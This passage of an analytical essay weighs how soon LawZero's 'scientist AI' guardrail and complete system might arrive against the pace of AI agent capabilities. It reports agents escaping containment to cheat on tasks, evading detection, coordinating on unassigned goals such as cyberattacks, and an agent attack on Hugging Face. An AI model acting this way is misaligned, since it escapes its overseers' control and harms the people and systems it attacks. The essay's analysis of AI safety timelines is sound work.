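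A demonstration of the guardrail should be judged separately from a useful product. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that the system's first job would be to serve as a guardrail. This is the closest thing to a dated promise so far. The probabilistic approach should do little to lower confidence in a demonstration, because Bayesian researchers had no trouble producing prototypes. Delays like the Automatic Statistician's are more likely than outright failure.

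The ratio for a guardrail that is useful in practice is 1/2 because alternatives that needed less compute often matched Bayesian methods. It is no lower because the guardrail can start from an existing model instead of replacing it.

LawZero's mathematical results provide limited support for this product. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the early version would be a "scrappy system" to which the mathematics probably wouldn't apply, though he thought it would probably be fine. LawZero also said that the safety argument covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, so a guardrail can still let a dangerous action through by ordinary mistake. Testing it against realistic attacks would therefore be more informative than proving another theorem.

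The record should lower confidence most in timelines for the complete system. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the team would continue training a leading model with the team's own objective, show that the model became more honest without losing ability, and then use that result to persuade people to pay for training a new system from scratch. The new system would then have to match the leading models. If showing the result, getting the funding and matching the leading models each had a 70% chance, given success in the earlier steps, the whole sequence would have a 34% chance of succeeding, even with no deadline.

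Bengio believes scientist AI could be more capable than current systems. He told 80,000 Hours that it would break its reasoning into statements that support one another, as in a mathematical proof, whereas current models can produce plausible nonsense that passes the tests used in training. Reasoning this way might be an advantage. But in 2019 he also expected more structure to help, and frontier models learned to reason well without the structure he proposed.

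Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, raised the further concern that a system that only predicts can't learn by acting. Bengio replied that it could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, and could estimate which experiment would best distinguish between two theories. This reply is convincing for science, where researchers can run the experiment, but less so for practical skills such as operating a computer, at which current models improved through a lot of trial and error.

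### How soon agentic systems become dangerous

A discounted forecast is most useful when compared with an estimate of how much time there is. In *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio (2025) used the organisation METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. According to his slides, this length had doubled every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. He extrapolated the curve to "human level within 5 years", or by about October 2030.

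Given ten years of failure, the time formula gives a 27% chance that a complete probabilistic system will arrive in the four years to late 2030. So if Bengio's extrapolation is right, agents will probably reach human level before a complete scientist AI exists. In three years, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 35-fold at the slower rate and about 500-fold at the faster one, so a system designed to match the 2026 frontier would be far behind by the time it was ready.

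Extrapolations of this kind can easily be wrong. A steady trend can slow down, and the ability to complete long software tasks is only part of what makes an agent dangerous, since it also needs access to important systems and a reason to misuse them. But the errors can go either way, and the events of 2026 suggest that agents can do serious harm without human-level ability. In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

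Bengio told CBS News that he now expected things to go wrong earlier than he had before Anthropic's Mythos model showed its hacking ability and before the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As a result, he said, LawZero had changed its research programme to aim for shorter-term goals. The change makes an early guardrail more likely, but it probably also delays the complete system unless the new funding makes up for it.

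Sceptics make a similar criticism, according to Wiblin's (2026) introduction to the interview. They argue that frontier capabilities are advancing so fast, and are so expensive to match, that scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. The illustrative numbers support that worry for the complete system, but much less for the guardrail. A guardrail that reached customers in 2028 would be too late to prevent the incidents of 2026 but could still prevent later ones.

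Bengio told 80,000 Hours that deploying the guardrail would reduce some of the risk and so allow more time to develop the more ambitious version. For that to work, companies would have to install it in their most capable systems, and it would have to keep detecting harm as those systems improved. Companies might also use the added protection to release more powerful agents sooner, which would leave less time than he hopes.
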